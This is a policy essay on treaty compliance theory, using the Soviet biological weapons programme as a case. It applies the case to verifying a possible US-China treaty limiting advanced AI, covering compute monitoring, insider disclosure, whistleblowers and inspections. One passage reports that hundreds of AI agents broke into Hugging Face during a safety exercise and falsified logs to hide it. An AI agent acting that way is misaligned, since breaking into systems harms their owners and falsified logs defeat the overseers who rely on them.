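Much of this work starts from the legal scholar Louis Henkin's remark that nearly all states keep nearly all their international obligations nearly all of the time. In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) note that nobody seems to have supplied evidence for this and that a fair count would be hard to design. For example, they ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They still think it sensible to assume that states tend to comply.

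They argue partly from bureaucratic habit. Officials have little time, so they follow existing rules instead of weighing the pros and cons afresh each day. Once a state adopts a treaty, those rules include the treaty's. Officials who dislike the treaty usually argue about what it means, because "an advocate of outright violation bears a heavy burden of persuasion". Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had made a similar point in 1961, observing that the United States government pays when its own courts rule against it, though no stronger power could force it to.

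Negotiation is supposed to help too. A government preparing for treaty talks has to consult many of its agencies, which adjust their aims as they bargain with one another. The negotiators may later have to run the treaty. In the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the delegates at its meetings were largely the people who had drafted it, and a violation embarrassed them personally.

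Chayes and Chayes think most breaches come from unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take. Their approach, which scholars call managerial, relies on technical help, openness and persistent demands for an explanation until the offender has to comply or openly defy the rule. They cite the Krasnoyarsk radar as a success for this approach.

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the State Department's chief lawyer, gives officials a larger role. His lecture *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (Koh, 1999) distinguishes complying with a rule from obeying it. A driver who slows from 100 miles an hour to 60 on seeing a police car is complying, while one who keeps to the limit on an empty road is obeying, because he has made the rule his own.

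Koh believes that states can change in the same way, through what he calls transnational legal process. Governments, campaigners and others first interact in a court, conference or other forum, which interprets the rule. Supporters then try to build that interpretation into domestic law and official routine, which Koh calls internalization. Government lawyers gain a mandate to check policy against the rule, and departments write procedures that follow it. If the state then breaks the rule, this causes friction, and its own bureaucracies may press its leaders to stop.

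One of Koh's examples shows the process in a routine case. In November 1992 the US Coast Guard stopped a boat of Haitian refugees ten miles off Florida and began planning to return them to Haiti. American policy allowed this on the high seas, but officials were supposed to bring anyone who had reached territorial waters ashore for legal proceedings. The United States had by then extended those waters from three miles to twelve. Someone pointed out a 1988 legal opinion to a senior Justice Department official, and after the departments conferred, the Coast Guard brought the boat in because of a rule about the sea, not about refugees.

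Koh did not design his theory for arms control. He says that states are still the main players there, and that theories based on national interest work better there than they do for human rights. He would probably expect his theory to face a harder test in Moscow than in Florida.

### The enforcement reply

The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but doubt that this is much evidence of habit or persuasion. States choose their treaties, and they may comply so well because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. The paper's analogy is a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds that an orchestra with fewer rehearsals plays no worse, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

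Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without it. Their example is two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no agreement. As the agreed cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to uphold a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't uphold a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

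These figures apply only to the invented tariffs, but the reasoning fits the Biological Weapons Convention well. The treaty was shallow for the United States, because Nixon had already given up the weapons, and even shallower for the many countries that had never had any. The number of compliant parties would therefore be high but would prove very little. The treaty was deep for the Soviet Union, which would have had to close institutes and disappoint powerful generals.

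Moscow also had little punishment to fear. The convention had hardly any formal enforcement provisions, which managerial scholars consider "almost irrelevant", according to Downs in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*. States usually enforce arms treaties by threatening to withdraw and build the weapons too. Xinyuan Dai notes that Downs and his co-authors found that the expectation of punishment helped to uphold some Soviet-American agreements that had no formal penalties. A Soviet leader who considered breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had to consider that the United States might build a missile defence, but one who considered breaking the biological weapons convention had less reason to worry that Washington would rebuild an arsenal it considered militarily useless.

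Punishment doesn't have to be of the same kind as the offence, so the United States could have withheld trade or credits. But a government can't punish a violation it hasn't discovered. The tariff example assumes that the violation has been discovered, whereas secrecy prevented Western governments from learning the full size of the Soviet programme until Pasechnik defected.

The case is also evidence against the selection argument. Downs and colleagues expect states to avoid spending much effort on treaties they will continually violate, but the Soviet Union negotiated the convention for years and violated it from the first day. A state may sign a demanding treaty it plans to violate if it expects the violations to go undetected.

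### From a rule to a result

The Coast Guard story shows what any official needs to carry treaty norms into government. He must know the rule, learn the relevant facts and have permission to object, and somebody with power must listen. He must also believe that he will be safe afterwards, since fear of punishment can keep him from speaking.

| Step | 1972, signing the convention | 1980, answering questions about Sverdlovsk | January 1990, proposing to say more | 1992, negotiating with Britain and the United States |
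|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learns the facts | Probably not, except perhaps Gromyko | Probably not; the ministry relied on what other bodies told it | In part; how much Karpov knew is unclear | Knew of the past programme but little about the military sites |
| May object | Had no recognised part in weapons decisions | Could have asked questions, but there is no sign that anyone pressed them | Circulated a draft, which party staff said he had no right to do | Yes; the ministry led the delegation |
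| Someone with power listens | Not reached | Not reached | The defence minister objected, and nobody is known to have overruled him | Yeltsin issued a decree but put a weapons general in charge of it |
| Is safe afterwards | Not tested | Not tested | Criticised; no known punishment | No known punishment |

The Foreign Ministry always knew the rule. In 1972 and 1980 most of its officials probably could not apply it because they lacked the facts. By January 1990 Karpov knew enough to suspect that the official story was wrong, but he lacked the authority to act on it. Two years later the president had publicly admitted the programme and the ministry led the delegation, yet it could not open a military laboratory.

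The more the diplomats learned, the more progress they made before they failed. They learned much of it from foreign governments and defectors, because the Soviet state had no procedure for informing them.

An American case shows what it takes to complete every step. In 1975, a CIA officer mentioned the agency's work at Fort Detrick in response to the director's repeated order to report questionable activities. That order gave the officer permission to speak and a powerful listener, and it made punishment less likely, but nobody in Moscow gave Karpov such an order.

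### Seventeen years without obedience

The argument that the case refutes the theory rests on the Soviet Union's extensive involvement with the convention. Its diplomats helped to write the text, attended the review conferences and, from 1986, agreed to yearly declarations. Koh would count all of this as interaction and interpretation. The Soviet Union still broke the treaty until it dissolved, and in 1990 its foreign minister told the Americans that a law against violations was under consideration.

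Soviet officials did adopt the convention's language, but the programme's managers used it as cover. Biopreparat's "closed legend", or secret cover story, matched the convention's exception for protective work, and in 1980 Komplektov cited the false declaration of 1975 as evidence of good Soviet conduct. Koh's theory does not easily account for officials who learn a rule well and use it to disguise a breach.

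Bureaucratic habit can also protect a violation. Chayes and Chayes expect busy officials to continue established policy, and by 1990 the established policy was to deny everything. Karpov, who wanted to say more, therefore had to argue for changing the policy, while Yazov did not have to justify breaking the convention.

Supporters of the theory can answer that it doesn't guarantee success in any particular case. Koh says his process works only sporadically and its failures can be spectacular. Chayes and Chayes go further and call the general tendency to comply an assumption, which evidence can neither prove nor disprove. A single violation, however large, can't refute such a tendency.

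That answer defends the theory but also weakens it. Chayes and Chayes propose to judge the assumption by whether it is helpful, and for biological weapons it wasn't. They wrote in 1993 that Washington accused Moscow of many arms control violations each year, and that every accusation except the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar was open to honest dispute. The accusations had included biological weapons, and Yeltsin had admitted the programme the year before, but their article doesn't discuss it.

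They also say that wilful violations are rare, which they infer from "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs". But that familiarity cannot include violations that remain hidden. If Pasechnik and those who followed him had not defected, a survey of treaties in 1993 might have listed the convention as a modest success. Secret breaches make compliance look better than it is, and they are most likely where a treaty has no inspectors.

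### Officials with access

The theory probably holds only under conditions that were missing in Moscow. In its best examples, officials could see what their government was doing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, State Department lawyers knew what Kennedy was considering, so they were able to argue that the United States could not lawfully use force without approval from the Organization of American States. Chayes and Chayes think this argument contributed to his decision to begin with a naval quarantine instead of an air strike, though they don't claim that it settled the matter.

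Reagan's missile defence programme is a closer comparison to a secret laboratory. Congress insisted that research and testing stay within the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department, nominally independent of the programme, to check each proposed test against detailed internal rules. The unit could consider design features, such as limits on power, that outsiders might not be able to observe. According to Chayes and Chayes, it applied the rules conscientiously.

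Soviet officials had little reason to be reassured by this, because the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. But the unit's lawyers worked inside the department that ran the tests and saw the plans beforehand. There is no sign that the 15th Directorate had anyone comparable.

Chayes and Chayes suggest in a footnote that the Soviet arms control process was much like the American one, after "making allowances for a more compartmentalized bureaucratic structure". That may be fair for missiles, over which Soviet agencies bargained with one another at length. But for biological weapons, the Soviet process was so compartmentalized that it had little in common with the American one.

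Carcelli's *Bureaucratic Structure and Compliance with International Agreements* offers a more general explanation. In her model, dividing responsibility among several bureaucracies can weaken compliance because it insulates some officials from pressure to comply. Her data come from a 2001 agreement on foreign aid, which involved far less secrecy than a weapons laboratory, but the model fits the Soviet case rather well. The Foreign Ministry received and answered foreign governments' protests, while Biopreparat's managers reported to the 15th Directorate. For years, the diplomats probably shielded the people responsible from having to explain themselves.

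Koh rejects limiting the theory to democracies, which would exclude the Soviet Union. He argues that dictatorships also take part in international law and cites Libya, which carefully followed the rules on letters of credit. The CIA's hidden toxin is another reason to define the theory's limit by access instead of by type of government, because American officials were free to object to the toxin but hardly any of them knew it existed.

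### The diplomats who knew

Lack of access was not the only obstacle for Soviet diplomats, because they still failed once they had access. In 1990 the ministry delivered the Soviet denial even though Shevardnadze had Zaikov's letter admitting to the weapons, Bessmertnykh had the ambassadors' accusation, and Karpov, if Alibek's memory is right, recognised the denial as a lie.

The information may have reached the diplomats too late for them to stop the programme. In 1971 they had not yet told the world that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons, so the generals could not have used Yazov's argument about contradicting earlier statements. Biopreparat was also new or still on paper, and cancelling a plan is easier than closing dozens of institutes. But Brezhnev usually let the defence minister decide what forces the country needed, so an informed Foreign Ministry might have lost then too.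 We can't tell from the surviving evidence, because there is no record of an informed diplomat objecting in time.

Shevardnadze's conduct is harder to explain by timing. He sat on the Politburo, which gave him better access than most officials who carry treaty norms into government can expect.

Koh expects connections between issues to strengthen compliance, because a state that breaks one rule soon runs into difficulty over others. In 1990 the connections weakened compliance, because Shevardnadze needed the generals' consent to agreements on missiles and Germany. An official who cares about treaties in general may tolerate the violation of one to protect the rest.

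Supporters can add authority, good timing and a sympathetic leader to the theory's conditions. Each addition makes the theory more accurate but less informative. The claim that officials secure compliance when they have the facts, the power and the leader's support is close to the claim that states comply when powerful people want them to. People who think that states simply follow their interests would largely accept that.

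A state can give officials authority through procedure. The Soviet Foreign Ministry, for example, gained a veto over nuclear exports after the Libyan affair, although its officials had not become more powerful than the generals. With a similar veto over biological work, a deputy minister could have refused consent instead of asking the defence minister for a favour. But the generals usually agreed with the diplomats about nuclear proliferation, so nobody knows whether the veto would have survived a serious attempt to override it.

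### Did the rule have any force?

Some Soviet behaviour suggests that the convention mattered even to people breaking it. The concealment is weak evidence of this, because it began decades before the convention.

KGB officers' claim to new recruits that the Americans were cheating is more revealing. It was an excuse, and the officers needed one only if recruits might otherwise have thought the treaty applied to them. The officers may also have wanted to frighten the recruits into working harder. In either case, the recruits accepted the excuse and went to work.

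The Foreign Ministry's draft of January 1990 comes closest to what Koh describes. Foreigners' questions about Sverdlovsk had caused friction for ten years, and the department that had to answer them proposed a change of policy. Koh expects institutions to press for compliance partly because violations make their own work harder, so it doesn't matter much for the theory whether Karpov cared about the convention or was only tired of defending a story few people believed. But the ministry asked for very little, and it withdrew the request the day after Yazov objected.

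The plan to destroy the weapons had larger consequences. The Politburo expected inspections under the chemical weapons treaty and planned to give up only what the inspectors could recognise. Koh's speeding driver does much the same when he sees the police car. By Koh's standard, this was at most a move towards compliance, and only with the part of the rule that outsiders might soon be able to check.

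Chayes and Chayes can claim some support from this episode. They recommend openness partly because a state that expects to be discovered has less to gain from cheating, even if nobody punishes the cheating. Downs and his co-authors can reply that discovery worried Moscow because of what other governments might do next. The Politburo's reasons could fit either account, and probably included both an interest in the chemical treaty and a fear of scandal. Neither explanation depends on an official having carried the biological convention's norm into the government.

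Events after 1991 might have given Koh a better example, because Yeltsin's decree and the criminal law of 1993 wrote the ban into Russian law. Koh calls this legal internalization, and he expects such changes to become entrenched as institutions adjust to them. But Russia removed the offence from its criminal code three years later, and its military laboratories had still not admitted a foreign inspector.

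## What would the same secrecy do to an AI treaty?

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed only to talk. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. Neither quoted passage names the office that will run the channel or defines an incident. The two governments also use different words for the subject, which Washington calls "super intelligence".

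In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the US and China also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which reports his speech, does not make clear whether the exchange planned for that month had taken place. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's Foreign Ministry has explained the agreement for the Chinese side. Neither the Treasury nor the Foreign Ministry builds advanced AI, so each would rely on others for the facts.

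This is a small problem while the two governments have promised only to talk, but a treaty with real limits would give them something to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop work on AI far more capable than people. The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that some 2025 models had already passed, and put training above 10^22 operations under international monitoring. It would also ban some research, because better methods let a developer get the same result from fewer chips. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will to adopt it.

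### Who would carry the rules

The foreign ministry lawyers who negotiated an AI treaty would know its text, and the staff of national AI institutes, which test models for governments, would know the technology. The draft also has each country create or empower a domestic agency to explain the research ban to scientists, punish violations and pass reports of accidental discoveries to the treaty's technical body. Even the modest US-China incident channel would need technical staff, the China specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, and both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents.

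These officials could all do their jobs well and still miss a violation by their own government. Under the draft, each country "prohibits and prevents" banned research, much as Article IV of the biological convention requires it to do for weapons work. The domestic agency has duties towards "domestic researchers and organizations", but the article that creates it gives it no explicit right to enter its own country's military sites, a right the Soviet Foreign Ministry did not have.

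Governments already keep some AI work secret. The Japan Times (2018) carried a Reuters report that the Pentagon had several classified programmes using AI to help anticipate nuclear missile launches. The few public details were in the budget, obscured by "nearly impenetrable jargon". These programmes broke no treaty, and the report is old, but a diplomat who relied on the budget would have learned very little. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes a much larger project, with a new data centre, tight security from the start, and close links to intelligence operations against similar projects abroad. Its security staff would have an ordinary reason to keep treaty lawyers out, whether or not the work was lawful.

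Treaty officials would also struggle to see what happens inside private companies. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Soviet officials could be deceived only by people, but a compliance official who asked a company for its logs after such an incident could receive records falsified by AI agents and not by any employee.

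### Fermenters and data centres

Large AI projects are in some ways easier to find than Biopreparat's factories, because a fermenter is ordinary equipment in a medicines plant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, points out that high-end AI chips are specialised and that the data centres housing them take up a lot of space and power. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* adds that these data centres need sophisticated cooling. Inspectors could also follow the chips from the factory, since a few companies make nearly all the most advanced ones.

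Compliance with a limit on computing is also easier to judge than compliance with the biological convention, whose ban depends on what the work is for. An inspector would need to establish how many operations a training run used, but not why anyone wanted the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to check confidential information. The report offers much less hope of verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices.

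But finding a building doesn't reveal everything that happens inside it, as American analysts learned from the military compound in Sverdlovsk. According to Brookings, computing once went mainly on training, but running existing models and doing research now appear to account for a growing share. A company could therefore have a huge data centre for lawful reasons and do some banned research there. Biopreparat had to keep up civilian work partly to support its cover story, but an AI company with millions of customers would hardly need one.

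Small research projects may be harder to find than anything Biopreparat did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. The 2025 draft would permit such clusters anyway, since it allows up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 that year, outside monitored sites.

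A method that works on eight chips may fail on thousands, so developers often have to test it at a larger scale, which would expose them to monitoring again. But the amount of computing needed for a given result has been falling by about two-thirds a year, according to a study Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years. The research ban is supposed to slow this trend, so a failure to enforce it would gradually weaken the limits on chips as well.

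Scher comes closest to rejecting comparisons with past weapons programmes. He writes that AI research looks harder to detect than its historical analogues, because only its chips and data centres are conspicuous. OpenAI, in a paper on international security, suggests the early Cold War as perhaps the closest parallel, because several powerful technologies then forced governments to rethink security altogether. That comparison is about how states adapt to new technology, so it doesn't conflict with using Biopreparat to think about what ministries hide from one another. Scher's objection matters more, because an AI treaty office that could find large data centres would know more than the Soviet Foreign Ministry did in 1980, but might still learn nothing about a dozen researchers with a rack of chips.

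AI projects also involve far fewer people than Biopreparat, which employed at least 30,000. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, using the names listed in the papers that introduced the models. These counts leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as builders, maintenance crews and suppliers' staff. An engineer training a large model usually knows that it is a large model, whereas a Soviet technician growing bacteria might have believed he was helping to make a vaccine.

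The engineer may not know what his government has told other countries, though. If nobody showed him its declarations, he could be like Pasechnik, who didn't know that a treaty banned his work.

An AI project may also need to stay secret for much less time if the state wants only a short lead over its rivals. Moscow broke the biological convention for 17 years. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

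### How long could thirty people keep a secret?

Suppose each of n insiders has the same yearly chance p of disclosing a secret project. Each stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, so if they act independently, all of them stay silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^(nt).

If 30 insiders know the secret, about as many as had full clearance at Vector, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it each year, the probability that it lasts five years is 0.995^150, or about 47 per cent. The probability that it lasts 15 years is 0.995^450, or about 10 per cent. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

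| Insiders and yearly chance of disclosure | Still secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people, 0.5% each | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| 30 people, 1% each | 74% | 22% | 1% |
| 300 people, 0.5% each | 22% | 0.05% | Practically zero |
| 30 people, all at 0.1% or all at 0.9%, with equal probability | 87% | 56% | 33% |

In the last row, the insiders' chances of disclosure are no longer independent. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but everyone's chance is low or high together, as it might be if they all worked under the same security service. This makes the secret about three times as likely to last 15 years. Real insiders do influence one another. A defection may encourage a colleague to follow, or lead to a crackdown that frightens everyone else into silence.

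The chance of disclosure wouldn't stay constant either. An insider might become more likely to disclose the project when he travels abroad, quarrels with a manager or begins to fear what it could do, and less likely once he has a family to protect or has done enough illegal work to fear prosecution. The number of people who could disclose it changes too, because those who leave the project still know about it.

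Biopreparat shows that the simple calculation can be badly wrong. If each of its 9,000 key scientists and engineers had had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of disclosing the programme, about 45 would have done so annually. But more than 14 years passed between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. Compartmentalisation had left most employees unable to prove anything. Even a disclosure may not settle whether a country broke a treaty, as the early émigré reports about Sverdlovsk showed.

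The first column is the most worrying for an AI treaty. Even if a treaty doubled each insider's chance of speaking, 30 people would have a 74 per cent chance of keeping a one-year project secret. Automation could make the group smaller. Scher expects AI systems to take over much more of AI research within several years, and Baker and colleagues warn that this would weaken any system that relies on staff to report violations. They suggest that developers could train AI systems to report violations, but admit that people could remove the training. Removing it would require at least one more insider.

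### Helping officials inside the government

Soviet diplomats first lacked the facts and later lacked the authority to use them. A treaty could try to give officials both.

The most direct remedy would be for the treaty to require every government to name a compliance office with the right to enter any large computing site, including military ones, and to see plans for training runs before they start. The office would be stronger if nobody could begin a run above the limit without its signature, much as the Soviet Foreign Ministry had to approve nuclear exports after 1982. It would need engineers with high security clearances, who are scarce and expensive, and its reviews would delay lawful work.

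Security officials would object that a foreign intelligence service could recruit any extra person given access. They would have a point, particularly about an office whose staff regularly meet foreigners. But those extra people could also expose a violation. With the figures used above, adding ten compliance officials to a secret project of 30 people would reduce its chance of staying secret for five years from 47 to 37 per cent.

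Armed forces are likely to ask for an exemption. Scher and colleagues expect that military and intelligence agencies may not want their data centres monitored at all, so the draft lets inspectors use different methods at sensitive sites but still requires proof that nobody is doing banned work there. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that rules without a military exemption may need checks strong enough to defeat a determined cheat. An exemption would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would also give governments an obvious place to hide a secret project.

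The draft contains another risk for compliance officials. Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty's research body might adapt intelligence agencies' methods of compartmentalising shared information. One common rule forbids anyone to pass information on without the consent of the agency that supplied it, and can apply even to oversight bodies. The rule would help to protect military secrets, but it could also let an army tell the treaty's inspectors something without its own country's foreign minister finding out.

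Declarations could be harder to falsify if named people signed them, because foreign governments would know whom to hold responsible. In 1980 they did not know who was responsible for Komplektov's assurance. Scher proposes that AI organisations regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each confirming that no banned research is under way or planned. He takes the idea partly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the heads of American companies to certify their accounts and allows criminal penalties for false statements.

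This would be cheap, though Scher thinks it wouldn't stop a highly competent violator. His proposal covers organisations such as AI companies, so a treaty would have to extend it to ministries and armed forces to cover a case like Biopreparat. The signers would also need access to the work they were vouching for, or they might unknowingly sign something false. Governments could object that foreign spies could use a list of signatures to choose whom to approach. A treaty could reduce that danger by keeping the names with the domestic agency, but foreign governments would then have to trust that agency.

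Whistleblower protection would help an official who has found something wrong and is afraid to report it. The draft covers public officials as well as employees. It bans dismissal, threats and prosecution, cancels contracts that forbid disclosure, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and inspectors' interviews as feasible within a year, much sooner than most technical methods.

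But the government breaking the treaty would also have to enforce the ban on retaliation. Asylum helps people who can leave the country, as Pasechnik did. It does less for somebody like Karpov, who presumably wanted to keep his job. He would have gained more from a clear rule that officials may discuss a suspected violation inside the government without asking permission.

Secret communication would be hard under heavy surveillance, so Baker and colleagues suggest that each country regularly send relevant staff to a building that the other side's inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit didn't give a whistleblower away. Inspectors could also show an engineer the parts of his employer's declaration that concern his work and ask him whether they were true. This is one of the few proposals that deals with Pasechnik's problem, because it would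 show the official claim to somebody who knew the facts.

Such visits would take up a lot of working time, and some companies in the AI supply chain have around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to choose whom to see. Governments would also fear that the other side was using the meetings to recruit spies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rewards for whistleblowers could look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list and let employees tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets.

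A leader who wants the truth can make reporting easier without foreign help. Scher cites a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal powers. Similar orders from his successor, Colby, led to the discovery of the hidden toxin. Such an order costs almost nothing and raises few security objections if the reports stay inside the government. It would have done little in Moscow in 1990, because the people who could have issued it were hiding the programme.

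### Checking from outside

Outside inspection would matter most when a country's leaders know about the violation. The draft would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a request for a challenge inspection. Both the accusing and the accused country would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

But the inspection can go ahead only if the treaty's Executive Council agrees by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and the draft doesn't exclude a suspected country from the decision. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union had a similar advantage through its veto in the Security Council. Scher points to a stronger model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection. No country has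 requested one, so nobody knows how well that rule would work in practice.

The 24-hour delay is also riskier for AI than for a weapons factory, because a research team could delete or transfer its files in that time, even if inspectors searched every car leaving the site. Nobody could remove a row of large fermenters overnight without attracting attention, and chips would also be harder to move than files.

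The main security objection is that inspectors might learn how to copy a valuable model or discover what an intelligence agency uses its computers for. They would also want to visit sites on both sides, and arguments about reciprocal visits helped to wreck the trilateral talks of the 1990s. An AI treaty would raise another version of the old dispute about where a site ends. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Their draft makes each of the three countries responsible for preventing the activity on its own territory.

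Interviews would be less intrusive than searches, and chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to question staff. Scher includes officials among the people inspectors should interview and suggests research into better lie detection. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it. Even perfect lie detection would also miss the problem that Soviet secrecy created, because a diplomat who sincerely believed the story about contaminated meat would have passed the test.

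Short deadlines for answers have a similar weakness, because an official with only a few days can do little more than ask the department under suspicion what to say. The draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself. Komplektov took only three in 1980, and his explanation was false.

Inspectors could monitor chips, power and data traffic without relying on the foreign ministry's assurances. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes devices on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would record a hash, a short code calculated from the data that passed through. An auditor could later demand the original data and send it to a secure facility, which would check it without revealing the contents. If the owner supplied altered data, the codes wouldn't match.

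These systems need a lot of work before governments could rely on them. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might require a sensor or network device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. The strongest network devices would also require changes to the hardware around the chips. Security agencies would worry that the equipment could leak military data or give an enemy a way into the system. Baker and colleagues propose that each side inspect the devices and that auditors examine the records only on site.

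The devices also wouldn't find a data centre that inspectors didn't know about, which Scher considers the hardest problem. The nuclear record gives some reason for concern. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early nuclear safeguards that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Other countries discovered these weapons programmes, or their owners abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. Later, stronger verification systems had no known major failures.

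Finding hidden sites therefore depends largely on methods that don't require the suspect's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* puts satellites and other national intelligence tools in a separate category for this reason. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, suggests looking for undeclared data centres in records such as public procurement databases. This would be cheap and need no secret sources, but a government could keep a military project's purchases out of public records or spread them among several companies.

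Intelligence agencies have reason to hold back what they find, because publishing it may reveal how they got it. The draft treaty gives the United States and China everything its technical body collects, and lets both use their intelligence services for their own verification. It doesn't require those services to share their findings with their own country's compliance office. Chinese intelligence could therefore learn of an American violation before the American officials responsible for the treaty do, much as Western governments learned about Biopreparat before most Soviet diplomats did.
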